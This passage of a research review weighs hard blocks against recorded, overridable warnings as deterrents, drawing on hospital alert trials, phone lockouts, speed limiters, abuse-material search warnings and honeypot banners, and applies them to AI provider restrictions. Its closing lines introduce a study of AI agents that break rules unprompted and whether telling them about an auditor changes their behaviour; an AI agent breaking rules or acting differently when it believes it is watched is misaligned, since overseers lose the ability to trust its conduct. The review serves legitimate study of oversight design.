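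Research on recording has a particular problem when participants know that someone is watching. Anthropic's testers knew that they were being evaluated, though not on what. That may be tolerable in a study of attention, but it spoils the comparison in a study of recorded overrides, because the participants who are supposed to feel unobserved also feel watched. For a similar reason, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues avoided the laboratory in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* and tested browser warnings on people's own computers.

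Most studies are also too short to show whether deterrence lasts. The browser experiment ran for ten days, and Yan's participants finished in about 11 minutes. Neither is long enough for people to find out whether anyone acts on a log.

Finally, designers tend to change several things at once. Google changed the wording of its warning and the links beneath it together, so the 3.8 points measure the combined effect. A typical recorded override for an AI model would add a warning, a box for a reason and a notice that the provider keeps a record. If misuse then fell, the cause might be the warning, having to type a reason or knowing that the override is recorded. A company that credited the record might remove the box to save users time, and lose most of the benefit if typing a reason was the main deterrent.

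### The experiment that would answer the question

A better study would randomly assign people who trigger the same restriction to one of three versions:

- a hard block, with a notice that the provider records the attempt;
- an override, with the same notice;
- an override without the notice, where the provider keeps no record under the person's name.

Everything else would stay the same, including the wording of the warning and the number of clicks to get past it. Comparing the recorded override with the unrecorded one would show the effect of recording, and comparing it with the block would show the effect of being able to proceed. Each person would have to keep the same version for months, because people learn from what happened last time.

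The researchers would still need to count what people do in the unrecorded group. Felt and colleagues used a method that could work here. Chrome sent Google reports that nobody could trace to the user, and only from people who had agreed to share statistics.

Following people outside the product is harder. An employer could check whether staff moved to other chatbots on company computers, and could plant fake clients in its database to see whether anyone contacted them later. A public provider sees much less, but it can ask others for data. Umbach and colleagues obtained daily visitor counts from several helplines that Google's warning recommends, and found that visits rose when the warning changed. These counts measure behavior outside the product, but they track people seeking help, not people offending elsewhere.

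The study would also have to be large. Suppose that 20% of would-be misusers give up at an unrecorded override and 30% at a recorded one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² ≈ 290

would-be misusers, where 7.84 is the standard factor for those two error rates. If only 1% of the people who trigger the restriction mean harm, that is 29,000 people in each group, or 87,000 in all. Even this assumes that the researchers can tell afterwards which ones they were.

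Some restrictions are too important to test this way. Kireyev points out that an experiment on refusals requires the provider to deliberately answer risky requests it would otherwise refuse. No company should do that with requests for help making a biological weapon. A company could reasonably run such an experiment on a filter that stops staff from pasting customer addresses into a chatbot, where a mistake does limited damage and many companies already allow overrides.

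No published study appears to have run this experiment on an AI system. Yan compared three ways of controlling an agent and randomly assigned most participants, but the agent initiated the excess actions, and none of the three was a block imposed by someone else. Kireyev's comparison comes closest to testing a block, because chance partly determined which users the model refused. But it did not compare refusals with a recorded override, and it measured whether people kept chatting, so a user who kept pressing for a forbidden answer counted the same as a satisfied one.

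## Does behaviour change more when a limit cannot be overridden?

In most studies that tried a firm limit and a milder one on the same behaviour, the firm limit changed it more. But only a few of these studies assigned people at random, and in several the two limits differed in other ways besides whether people could override them. Most of the people studied also had no wish to do harm, such as doctors ordering tests or students trying to use their phones less.

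### Blocking a dangerous prescription

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. In a study published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a way to stop clinicians prescribing the two together. They randomly divided 1,981 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals into two groups. When a clinician in the first group ordered either drug for a patient already on the other, a window appeared with a message that the system could not process the order.

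According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, a clinician blocked from ordering the antibiotic had two ways to proceed. She could state in the order that the patient needed it to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems, or she could phone the pharmacist. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop". The name fits because a clinician who phoned had to deal with someone else, as with any hard block, but one who was willing to type the single approved reason could proceed alone.

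The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the first group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group.

Published summaries disagree about what the control group faced. AHRQ's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary from the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, says the alert beat "a less stringent warning", which sounds like a pop-up that clinicians could click past. But HealthExec, Penn Medicine and the trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Computer Stop Order Alert to Prevent Concurrent Prescribing of Trimethoprim/Sulfamethoxazole and Warfarin*, all describe an intervention by pharmacists. Under the hospitals' normal practice, a pharmacist phoned anyone who had prescribed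 both drugs and recommended against the combination. The trial therefore compared an on-screen near-block with a pharmacist's advice, and it can't show how well an overridable alert would have worked.

Surprisingly, the window did much better than the phone call. The ten-minute limit may explain part of the gap, because the window appeared at once, while a pharmacist's call after fifteen minutes came too late to affect the count.

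The university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months because four patients in the alert group had received a drug late. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, and International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. None of the four came to harm, according to Penn Medicine. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the alert was so obviously better that it would be unethical to leave the control group with phone calls. It allowed the trial only on condition that someone watched for harm to patients.

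Four delays in 194 alerts is about 2%. Whether that is too many depends on how many bleeds the alert prevented, which a count of orders doesn't measure. Not every avoided order would have been a mistake. Penn Medicine says about 300 patients a year at the hospitals receive both drugs, and some of them, such as certain HIV patients, need both.

The designers had foreseen one good reason for the combination, prevention, and built it into the alert, but it apparently didn't apply in the cases that mattered. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, describes the delayed antibiotic as necessary for treatment, not prevention. It also says that clinicians in the warfarin cases had stopped the drug inadvertently.

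### Asking for a reason instead

The same group's second trial tested something closer to a recorded override. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, studied warfarin combined with anti-inflammatory painkillers, another pairing that can cause bleeding. They randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts. One was the passive notice that came with the hospital's software. The other required a response. According to the trial's registration, which Syfrah reproduces, the prescriber had to pause and enter a specific "reason for override".

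Requiring clinicians to respond to an alert made no measurable difference. They dropped the order after 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of the passive ones. After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high when a response was required, but the plausible range was 0.69 to 2.16, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest reduction in inappropriate orders or a fairly large increase.

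This result is disappointing for anyone who hopes, as accountability theory predicts, that having to type a reason will make people think harder. However, the trial tested only the box, and the result might differ if an employer told staff that a manager would read every reason.

The difference between the 57% response to a near-block and the 25% response to a request for a reason may come partly from the drugs involved. The two trials overlapped in time and their clinicians were probably similar, but the near-block concerned warfarin with the antibiotic, which Strom regards as one of the very few drug interactions that have proved to matter. If the clinicians shared that view, they had better grounds for ignoring the other trial's alert, which was about painkillers.

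### Hard and soft stops compared directly

The 2018 review by Powers and colleagues found four studies that compared hard stops with soft stops. TechTarget reports that hard stops did better in three of them.

In the fourth study, staff had to renew orders to keep patients in restraints. Both kinds of alert led to more renewals than no alert, but the researchers found no difference between the two in the number of orders or the time it took to renew them. A likely explanation is that staff already intended to renew the orders but had forgotten, in which case a reminder would be enough and a block would add nothing.

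None of the four studies compared rates of patient harm under the two designs, so "better" here means that staff followed the alert more often. The wider review of 32 papers does list some harms. When one hospital made doctors record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a note, they recorded it no more often than before and began to avoid the template. In another study, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. A third hospital introduced a compulsory pain assessment, and many staff completed it in the fastest way, even if their entries were inaccurate. A block that people get past by filling in a form can therefore make records less accurate as well as take up staff time.

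Only one of the comparisons measured an effect on the delivery of care, and it found that hard stops saved more money by preventing duplicate laboratory tests.

### Duplicate laboratory tests

Doctors often order a blood test that a colleague has already ordered that day, which costs money and takes blood from the patient for no benefit. Cleveland Clinic has used both a hard stop and an overridable alert against these duplicates for more than a decade, and *Reducing duplicate testing* (Procop, Keating and colleagues, 2015) compared the two. Under the hard stop, a doctor who wanted the repeat test had to phone the laboratory and justify it. Under the "Smart Alert", the doctor could dismiss the warning without giving a reason. The hard stop prevented 92.3% of the duplicates that triggered it, and the Smart Alert prevented 42.6%.

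The gap of about 50 percentage points is as wide as the one assumed in the earlier example of when a block is justified. But the hard stop ran at the clinic's main campus and the Smart Alert at its regional hospitals, so differences between the sites may explain part of the gap. According to lecture slides by Procop, who co-chaired the clinic's committee on laboratory testing, the regional hospitals had practitioners from outside the clinic, and clerks and nurses entered some of the orders there. A clerk entering a doctor's written order has little reason to cancel it after seeing the alert.

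The other weakness matters more for recorded overrides. The hard stop required a justification and the Smart Alert didn't, so the study can't separate the effect of needing someone else's help from the effect of having to explain oneself. The painkiller trial suggests that requiring a typed reason with the Smart Alert would have reduced the difference only a little, though explaining oneself to a person on the phone may have more effect.

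The difference has since grown. Cleveland Clinic's *Laboratory Stewardship Committee 2024 Annual Report* (2025) says the hard stop fired 14,952 times in 2024, and only 107 of those orders (0.7%) went ahead after a call. The overridable alert at the regional hospitals stopped about 15% of duplicates, and doctors were dismissing a growing share of the alerts. It still prevented more tests in total (20,086 against 14,845), because at a 15% success rate it must have fired about nine times as often as the hard stop. The clinic planned to replace it with hard stops.

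The clinic calls the hard stop 99% effective, which assumes that every order it blocked was unnecessary. If a doctor needed the repeat test but had no time to phone, the blocked order would still count as a success. The clinic has some evidence that this was rare. IVTeam reproduces the abstract of an earlier study in which Procop's group searched two years of records for patients harmed by the block. The block had stopped 11,790 orders, and the group found no reports of harm.

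The way the clinic chose which tests to block partly explains that safety record. It began with 13 tests that it thought nobody could need twice in a day, and asked its medical staff to check the list. They removed one, uric acid, because doctors giving chemotherapy may need to measure it repeatedly to catch a dangerous breakdown of tumour cells. The clinic later extended the list to more than 1,200 tests and set up a quick process for removing tests from it. Its managers had agreed to the block only if doctors had a way to get a blocked test, and according to Procop very few doctors used it.

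Overridable alerts can do much better than 15%. Procop's slides describe two early pilots of a soft stop. It significantly reduced duplicate orders for tests that measure two viruses, but made no significant difference to orders for a test for the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*. Mainly specialists ordered the virus tests, while doctors of every kind ordered the *C. difficile* test. *Effectiveness of minimum retesting intervals in managing repetitive laboratory testing*, a study from a Croatian hospital, cites a soft stop elsewhere that led doctors to cancel 77% of the requests it flagged. A soft stop can therefore fail in one place and work nearly as well as a block in another, depending on who sees it and how good its advice is.

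A notice that doesn't interrupt anyone can also work. In *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians*, Horng, Joseph and colleagues (2019) put a red outline around the checkbox of any test that someone had already ordered during the patient's visit. Unintentional duplicates fell by 49% for laboratory tests and 40% for scans, but did not fall measurably for drugs. The study counted duplicates only when staff later cancelled one of the two orders, so it measured mistakes that people corrected once they noticed them, which are the easiest to prevent with information alone. Horng and colleagues also object that the savings claimed for Cleveland's hard stop leave out the time doctors spend on the phone.

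### Following up every override

*Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing in this research to a recorded override that someone reviews. Their 652-bed hospital in New York State had a high rate of positive tests for *C. difficile*, which causes diarrhoea. But laxatives cause diarrhoea too, and a sensitive test can find the bacterium in people it isn't making ill. Of 89 patients who tested positive, 35 had taken a laxative in the previous two days.

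The hospital first introduced a soft stop that advised doctors not to order the test for patients on laxatives. For six months, an infection control physician contacted every doctor who ignored it and asked them to cancel the test. The hospital also gave extra teaching to the departments that ordered the most tests. In the second phase, it blocked the test for patients on laxatives.

The soft stop made no difference to the hospital's standardised infection ratio, which compares reported infections with the number expected. The ratio fell significantly after the hard stop.

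In the inequality used earlier for the salesman, the chance that someone would notice an override was close to 100% during those six months, but the consequence was only a request from a colleague to cancel. A polite call may not be unpleasant enough to deter anyone, unlike the threat of jail in Nagin's example of overdue fines. An employer who reviews every override of an AI restriction but only sends a reminder could get a similar result.

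The study is still weak evidence. The hospital didn't assign doctors at random, and it introduced the hard stop after the teaching and the calls had already had time to take effect. The number of days patients spent in the hospital also changed over the three years. The review of 69 alert studies gives another reason for caution, because 50 of its 56 studies without random assignment (89%) reported better prescribing, compared with 8 of its 13 randomised trials (62%).

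A block also improves the outcome measure almost automatically. American hospitals must report each new positive test and can lose money if they have too many. A hospital that blocks tests will find fewer positives even if just as many patients are ill, and some patients on laxatives do have the infection. The lower ratio shows that the block stopped tests the soft stop had let through, but not that patients were better off.

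### Locking people out of their phones

Blocks also seem to work better on people trying to control their own habits. For *GoalKeeper*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2019) recruited students and others from a Korean university community who thought they used their smartphones too much. Each participant set a daily time limit. After a week of normal use, they spent one week with each of three versions of an app, in varying order.

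The first version only showed a warning when users passed the limit, with buttons to quit or continue. The second locked the phone for a minute, allowed 15 minutes of use, then locked it for longer, up to an hour at a time. Users could therefore override this limit, but only by waiting. The third version locked the phone until midnight except for calls and contacts.

| | Warning | Repeated short lockouts | Lockout until midnight |
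|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in daily use on weekdays | 32 minutes | 50 minutes | 74 minutes |
| Frustration (0 to 100) | 36.2 | 41.8 | 51.5 |

The stricter versions reduced use more, as one would expect, but with 36 people in the analysis, not all of the differences are reliable. The fall in use under the warning could have been due to chance. The full lockout reduced use clearly more than the warning did, but its advantage over the short lockouts narrowly missed statistical significance. At weekends, all three versions reduced use by similar amounts.

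When the warning appeared, 92% of participants pressed "continue". One said the guilt wore off after a few repeats. Even so, slightly more than half liked the short lockouts best, because they could still do something urgent in the 15 minutes between them.

The study probably overstates how well the lockouts worked. Kim and colleagues excluded data from four people who found a way around them. Others switched to a computer when their phone locked, and the app counted only time on the phone. Participants could also change their limit once a week, and 20 of them raised it during the week of the full lockout. Several had initially set a looser limit because they feared being locked out, whereas the warning encouraged some to set a stricter one. An AI provider may face the same trade-off, since it can reasonably show a warning for many more kinds of request than it can block.

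A later phone experiment compared constant friction with a lockout that users could override. The University of Michigan's *Managing screen time by making phones slightly more annoying to use* (2024) reports that interfering with swipes and taps reduced screen time about 16% more than "forcibly locking users out", but the lockout in its illustration offers the user one more minute, fifteen more minutes or no limit for the rest of the day. The experiment therefore shows only that constant friction can work better than a prompt people can dismiss. It is not evidence against a block that users cannot override, so it does not contradict the earlier experiment.

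### Limiting the speed of cars

Of the behaviours in these studies, speeding is the closest to misuse, because drivers know the rule and break it for their own benefit. Between 2004 and 2006, British researchers lent drivers 20 cars fitted with speed limiters, for six months each. The device, known as intelligent speed adaptation, prevented the accelerator from taking the car above the local speed limit. Drivers could override it by pressing a button or flooring the pedal, and it came back on when they slowed down or entered a new speed zone.

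Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues (2008), in *Executive Summary of Project Results*, compared the four months with the speed limiter to the month before and the month after. The 79 drivers who completed the trials sped less on most kinds of road while the limiter was on, and very high speeds fell the most. Much of the speeding returned in the month after. Lai and Carsten, in *What benefit does Intelligent Speed Adaptation ISA deliver*, add that drivers' speeds varied less with the limiter on, which may itself prevent accidents.

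A speed limiter that any driver could cancel with a thumb therefore reduced deliberate speeding, or at least the half-deliberate speeding that happens when a driver isn't watching the speedometer. It also worked on a truck driver in a separate trial, even though he disliked the limiter from the start and trusted it less the longer he used it. He never overrode it on 40 mph roads, did so only once on 50 mph roads, and sped less on every kind of road.

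The limiter was least effective where people most wanted to speed. Drivers overrode it for a larger share of their distance on 70 mph roads than on any others. Men overrode it more than women, younger drivers more than older ones, and people who had said beforehand that they intended to speed more than those who hadn't. But on 30 mph roads, drivers who intended to speed behaved much like the rest. Compared with private motorists, drivers using their employer's car overrode it less in town and more on fast roads, perhaps because they thought speeding in town was worse.

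No driver in these road trials had a limiter that they couldn't override. The case that such a limiter would do better rests on predictions. *Science behind ISA* (Carsten, 2016) combined the limiter's effects with published research on how speed affects crash risk. It estimated that a display showing the speed limit would prevent 2.7% of injury accidents among the vehicles that had it, and that an overridable limiter would prevent 12%. *Intelligent Speed Adaptation*, an earlier paper by Carsten and Tate, predicted that fitting every vehicle with a limiter that nobody could override would prevent 20% of injury accidents and 37% of fatal ones.

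The 12% and the 20% come from separate estimates, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. The higher figure also assumes that no vehicle exceeds the limit. With a real block, some drivers would tamper with it, and some would need to accelerate out of danger. To study the second problem, Carsten and colleagues tested overtaking with both kinds of limiter on 26 drivers in a simulator, since a driver who misjudges what a mandatory limiter allows could be stranded on the wrong side of the road. Drivers in the road trials said they felt less safe overtaking with the limiter, even though they could switch it off.

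### What carries over to AI

A provider can conclude from these studies that people usually stop more often at a block than at a warning, and that the difference can be very large. It should be more cautious about expecting the same figures in its own system.

The main reason is that most of these people wanted what the limit was meant to achieve. A doctor who learns at the block that her patient had the same blood test that morning is usually glad to cancel the second one, because she ordered it by mistake and didn't need to be deterred.

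The speeding drivers and the phone users are more like the opportunistic salesman, because in the moment they wanted what the limit restricted. The phone users ignored the warning almost every time, and the drivers who intended to speed overrode the limiter more than the others. If opportunistic people treat AI warnings the same way, a block's advantage could be larger for misuse than for mistakes, but only if the people it stops can't get what they want elsewhere.

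A hospital doctor whose laboratory refuses a blood test can't easily send the sample to another one. The phone users could switch to a computer, and some did. A public chatbot is more like the phone because people it refuses can try another tool, so the 92.3% from Cleveland is likely to be well above the share of misusers whom a refusal stops for good. A company that controls its employees' computers and allows only one AI tool is more like the hospital.

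None of these studies varied whether the system kept a record. Clinicians log in by name, and the limiters in the British cars stored data for the researchers, so overrides usually left a trace. The weak results for overridable limits therefore came mostly from settings where a record existed, which makes the studies more useful for comparing a block with a recorded override. But a provider can't learn from them how those limits would have done if people had expected the record to have bad consequences for them.

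Probably the most transferable finding is that the blocks caused problems for legitimate users whose needs the designers hadn't foreseen, even though both teams had provided for the obvious exceptions. The Philadelphia alert allowed for preventing a pneumonia but apparently not for treating an infection. GoalKeeper's designers kept phone calls available for emergencies and judged other apps less important, but one participant's phone locked while he was using it to find his way home from an unfamiliar shopping centre.

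An AI provider will find this harder, because a general-purpose model has far more uses than a second uric acid test. The provider can't list every good reason beforehand, so much depends on how quickly someone with an unlisted reason can get through. A Cleveland doctor gets a code over the phone. Helton waited a few days for access to Claude's security features, about as long as the longest delay in the Philadelphia trial, although delaying a test of a software flaw is seldom as dangerous as delaying an antibiotic.

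## Does telling people they are recorded stop them?

Warnings that mention the police or the law stop some people from doing something they know they shouldn't, but warnings that offer help instead seem to work almost as well, so it isn't clear how much the fear of being recorded adds. Most of the evidence comes from criminologists. Unlike the hospital researchers, they varied what people believed about being watched and studied people who wanted something illegal or close to it.

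### Young men on a decoy website

In 2017 Jeremy Prichard of the University of Tasmania and colleagues launched GetFit, a working bodybuilding website, and advertised it on social media to Australian men aged 18 to 30. Among its articles on diet and muscle they placed a fake advertisement for "Just Barely Legal", a site that supposedly showed women just above the legal age who might look younger. The researchers used this as a lawful stand-in for child sexual abuse material. Anyone who clicked the advertisement became a participant without knowing it.

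According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention programmes, GetFit sent some of the men straight to the pornography site's entrance page and showed the others one of four full-screen warnings first. One warning said that police may obtain IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection, to track users. Another said that viewing the material may be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest. The other two said that health professionals believed the material might lead viewers to become aroused by children or cause the women shown lasting distress.

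In the first trial, which had 419 participants, 27% of the men who saw no warning gave up at the entrance page, compared with 38% to 52% of those who saw one, depending on the message. The messages about tracing and illegality deterred the most men, and the one about illegality had the highest rate, 52%. Of every 73 men who would have gone in without a warning, the illegality message stopped about 25. That is about a third, close to the 30% assumed for an overridable limit in the earlier example.

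The threat of tracing may have contributed little to this. The tracing message did no better than the one about illegality, and even the weakest warning, about harm, turned away 38%. Tracing therefore added at most 14 percentage points to what that warning achieved. The groups other than the controls and the illegality group averaged about 73 men, few enough that chance alone could produce a gap of about 16 points.

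Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that the legal warnings did significantly better than no warning, whereas the effects of the harm messages were not statistically reliable. This is some reason to think that legal threats work better, but it does not show a statistically reliable difference between the two types of message.

The men who saw a warning had to click "enter" twice, once on the warning and once on the entrance page, while the control group had to click only once. No group saw a blank page or a neutral message with the same button, so the interruption itself may explain part of the effect.

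A later trial suggests that the threat of tracing matters even less. In *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 474 men to receive no warning, a deterrent message with a picture, a therapeutic message with a picture, or a therapeutic message without one. All three messages worked, although the therapeutic ones referred the men to confidential help rather than telling them that the police could find them.

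In the third trial, GetFit instead advertised free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* reports that 528 men tried to reach the site. Some saw a warning, endorsed by Australia's online safety regulator, that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. Others saw the same text with a nine-second animation in which a man uploads an image and is arrested.

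| Trial | What the men saw | Tried to enter |
|---|---|---|
| First | No warning | 73% |
| First | Illegality and possible arrest | 48% |
| First | Police tracing, or one of two kinds of harm | 48% to 62% |
| Second | No warning | about 73% |
| Second | Deterrent message with a picture | about 35% |
| Second | Therapeutic message | about 40% |
| Second | Therapeutic message with a picture | about 47% |
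| Third | No warning | 60% |
| Third | Sharing such images is a crime | 43% |
| Third | The same, with the animated arrest | 38% |

The percentages for the second trial are calculated from its published odds ratios. The deterrent message did somewhat better than the therapeutic ones, but chance could explain the smaller gap and, less plausibly, the larger one. The first two trials may share a control group, since each had 100 controls and about 73% of them tried to enter. If so, the second trial is not a fully independent check on the first.

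The animation was the only message in the three trials that showed somebody being caught. It lowered attempts by five more points, but that difference, too, could be due to chance.

None of these messages said that the website itself was keeping a record, as an AI provider's notice would. The men who read about IP addresses learned what the police may do, but had to guess whether they would do it. Still, the men are a fair comparison for the opportunistic salesman, because they came across something tempting while doing something else. A short message put many of them off, so a provider could reasonably expect a plain warning to have some effect on people like him, even if it doesn't mention a log.

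### Warnings on real searches

The decoy trials measured one click on a site with no content. Three evaluations studied people who were searching for abuse material, or had at least typed words that suggested they were. The results of these evaluations are much harder to interpret.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues used Ahmia, the search engine for Tor sites, to run the largest experiment on the wording of such warnings. People made 19.6 million searches there over 140 days in 2025, and 3.1 million of them triggered a warning because they contained a banned term. For the last 70 days, Ahmia replaced its old warning with nine new messages, one of them neutral. Some warned that searchers risked arrest and could lose their relationships, job or freedom. Others described the harm to children, said that getting help was easy, or asked searchers how the habit was making them feel. Ahmia usually showed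 one message all day, but on every tenth day it chose among them at random.

With the new warnings, the share that led to a click on a help link rose from 8.73% to 15.67%. A simpler page layout probably explains some of this rise, because even the neutral message reached 12.17% on the random days. But the researchers could not detect a fall in searches for banned terms, whichever message Ahmia showed. They estimated that the odds of a search containing a banned term fell by 8% when the campaign began, with a plausible range from a 25% fall to a 13% rise.

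There are several reasons why a warning would do less on Ahmia than in the GetFit trials, which may explain why the results appear to conflict. The search engine was already blocking these searches, so someone who ignored the warning still got nothing. The new message could only discourage another attempt. The researchers also compared the new messages with an older warning or a neutral one, never with no warning. Searches of this kind had already fallen by more than half since 2017.

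The threat of arrest was also weak, since people on Tor are hard to trace. Deterrence theory predicts that a weak threat won't reduce searches, but this result is a poor test of the theory, because the messages without a threat didn't reduce them either.

The way Ahmia counted searches could have hidden a real effect as well. Ahmia keeps only totals to protect its users, and it changed the message daily. If a user read about the risk of arrest on Monday and never came back, his absence would also lower the count on Tuesday, when Ahmia was showing a different message. Comparing the daily counts would therefore miss lasting deterrence.

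Since early 2021, Pornhub has shown British users a warning when they search for terms it associates with child abuse. The warning says that such material is illegal and links to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service. A chatbot was added in March 2022. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, found that these searches fell as a share of all searches over the following two years.

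The evaluators had planned to compare these figures with the period before the warning, but their data began in July 2021, months after the warning appeared, so they can't say how much it contributed to that fall or to the 82% who stopped after seeing it once. Also, not everyone who stopped had been looking for the material the warning was meant to deter. Some of the terms on the site's list were ambiguous, and one user told the chatbot that the search had been an accident.

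The closest thing to an experiment was in July 2023, when Pornhub switched the chatbot off for four weeks. That month 0.0875% of searches triggered the warning, compared with 0.0803% in July 2022, when the chatbot was on. However, the site had changed the warning's wording twice in the previous two months. The warning also stayed up throughout, so the comparison concerns only the chatbot.

The most useful evidence about recording comes from the notes of the helpline's staff. Several callers feared that they were now on a watch list or would be reported to the police. The warning had offered them *anonymous* help, but they had apparently concluded that somebody had noticed what they typed. They were partly right, because the warning appeared only after the system had detected certain words. These callers were a handful out of millions of warnings, and presumably the most anxious, but their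 fears suggest that people can feel watched without any mention of recording. That may be one reason why the therapeutic messages on GetFit did so well.

Umbach and colleagues make the same assumption about Google. They expected even its old warning, which mainly told people where to report abuse material, to deter people slightly by making them feel watched. Their study can't confirm this because it measured only the additional effect of the new wording, a fall of 3.8 percentage points in repeat searches. Google also did not choose at random which countries received the new wording.

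Even that effect's size depends on the comparison. When the researchers limited the group that received the new warning to European countries, the fall grew to 5.6 points. They also tried comparing languages within a country, such as English and Spanish in the United States, but abandoned this because the two groups were already following different trends before the change.

Only 0.73% of sessions included a click on a help button in Google's warning. Most people who stopped probably did so without visiting a help page, although some may have phoned a helpline.

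All three services withheld the material whatever the user did next. Google filtered its results, Ahmia blocked the search, and Pornhub redirected the user to the warning page. The evaluations therefore tested something closer to a refusal with a stern message than to a recorded override. They suggest that an AI provider could cut repeat attempts slightly by wording its refusals better, but they don't show how many people would stop if they could click past the warning and continue.

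### Intruders who have already broken in

In one study, criminologists at the University of Maryland put notices on computers that intruders had just broken into. Those intruders resemble a thief who wants a working exploit more closely than a young man who clicks on an advertisement does.

Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, set up computers on a university network solely to be attacked. Each computer rejected a set number of password guesses and then let the intruder in. About half displayed a long banner saying that unauthorised use could lead to prosecution, that the system recorded everything, and that the university might pass evidence to the police.

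Across two experiments with 588 computers and 4,826 break-ins, the banner shortened intruders' visits but didn't make them leave at once or come back less often. Criminologists call this *restrictive deterrence*, meaning that offenders carry on but in a way that lowers their chance of being caught. A shorter visit doesn't necessarily do less damage, because an intruder who wants one file may need only a few seconds to copy it. Similarly, if conversations got shorter after an AI provider announced monitoring, the provider would have trouble telling whether misuse had fallen.

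The test that best isolates recording is a second study by the same group, *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015). Its banner mentioned neither the law nor any penalty: "This system is under continuous surveillance. All user activity is being monitored and recorded." The researchers also varied whether the computer ran surveillance software, so on some machines the notice was false.

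The banner made no difference to how often intruders broke in. START's *A Surveillance Banner on Compromised Computer Systems Reduces Hackers’ Active Engagement* (2015), a summary from the research centre that supported the work, gives an average of 4.48 break-ins per computer with the banner and 4.44 without it. The sample of 660 computers makes this null result fairly convincing.

The disagreement is over what intruders did once inside. They can do little damage without typing commands. START reports that among intruders who stayed for at least 50 seconds, those who saw the banner were 8% less likely to type any. Among intruders who had typed nothing on their first visit, 38% typed something on the second if there was a banner, compared with 47% if there wasn't. Among those who had typed something on their first visit, the figures were 67% with a banner and 63% without, a small difference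 in the opposite direction.

Wilson and colleagues see "modest support" for deterrence in these results, while CrimeSolutions rates the banners "Ineffective". CrimeSolutions has the better case on whether a notice stops people, because across all intruders the banner had no reliable effect on whether they typed commands during the first visit. The encouraging results come from grouping intruders by what they did after seeing the banner, such as staying for 50 seconds. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but if the banner affects who stays, the people who remain in each group are no longer comparable.

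Testa and colleagues (2017) then studied what intruders did inside the system, in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*. According to CrimeSolutions, the long banner had no significant overall effect on whether intruders looked around the computer or changed file permissions.

The notice may have done so much less here than on GetFit for several reasons. The intruders had already committed a crime and put some effort into it, so leaving would have wasted the effort without undoing the offence. Many may have believed, perhaps correctly, that an American university couldn't find them. Some may not have read the banner. Nobody typed a command in 55% of the break-ins that Wilson and colleagues recorded, and some of those visitors may have been automated programs.

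The same reasons apply to a thief with a throwaway chatbot account. He probably assumed the provider kept a log before he saw a notice saying so, and he doesn't mind losing the account. If timing was part of the problem, a provider would do better to show its warning before giving any help than halfway through a task.

### What employees say they would do

Recording ought to work best on employees, because they log in under their own names and their employer can dismiss them. Employers also have a strong reason to want it to work, because they can't block everything. As *Deterring Unauthorized Access by Insiders* explains, giving each person only the access their job requires does nothing to stop them abusing that access. In many banks, hospitals and customer-service departments, finer restrictions aren't practical. A salesman, for example, needs the client list to do his job. Vance, Lowry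 and Eggett (2013), in *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems*, list fraud and the theft of intellectual property among the common results of employees abusing their access.

In their 2015 study, Vance and colleagues tested whether a system's screen design could deter people from breaking its access rules. More than 300 employees of a large organisation, who all used a system full of sensitive records every day, read scenarios about breaking the rules. The scenarios came with pictures of the system that varied in how accountable they would make a user feel. Vance's poster on the project, *Deterring Unauthorized Access by Insiders*, lists logging and auditing as separate features. An AI provider should treat them as separate too, since a log deters little if nobody reads it.

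The designs made employees feel more accountable and lowered their stated intention to break the rules. The effect depended on whether employees had the monitoring in mind at the time. The study defined awareness of monitoring as a state of "active cognition", according to TheorizeIt, an online guide to theories about information systems. A notice beside the button might meet that definition, but a line in the staff handbook wouldn't.

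However, these employees only said what they intended to do, and a question about breaking an employer's rules has an obvious right answer. The painkiller trial by Strom and colleagues measured what clinicians did, and found no such benefit from making them give a reason.

Research on warning messages shows that people's opinions about what works can differ greatly from what changes behaviour. In an earlier survey by Ó Ciardha and others, people judged that messages about self-control and distress would be best at getting searchers to seek help. On Ahmia, messages about distress had the smallest effect of the persuasive messages, and those about harm to children had the largest. The survey's participants were not Tor users, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the accountability study gives an employer good reason to try these designs, but it should not be treated as evidence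 that they prevent misuse. The employer could test the new screen by showing it to a random half of its staff and counting how many records each half opens without a work reason.

### Telling AI agents about an auditor

The rule-breakers in all of these studies were human. AI agents also break rules without being asked to by their users, and developers often propose monitoring as a remedy. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested in November 2026 whether telling agents about an auditor changes what they do.

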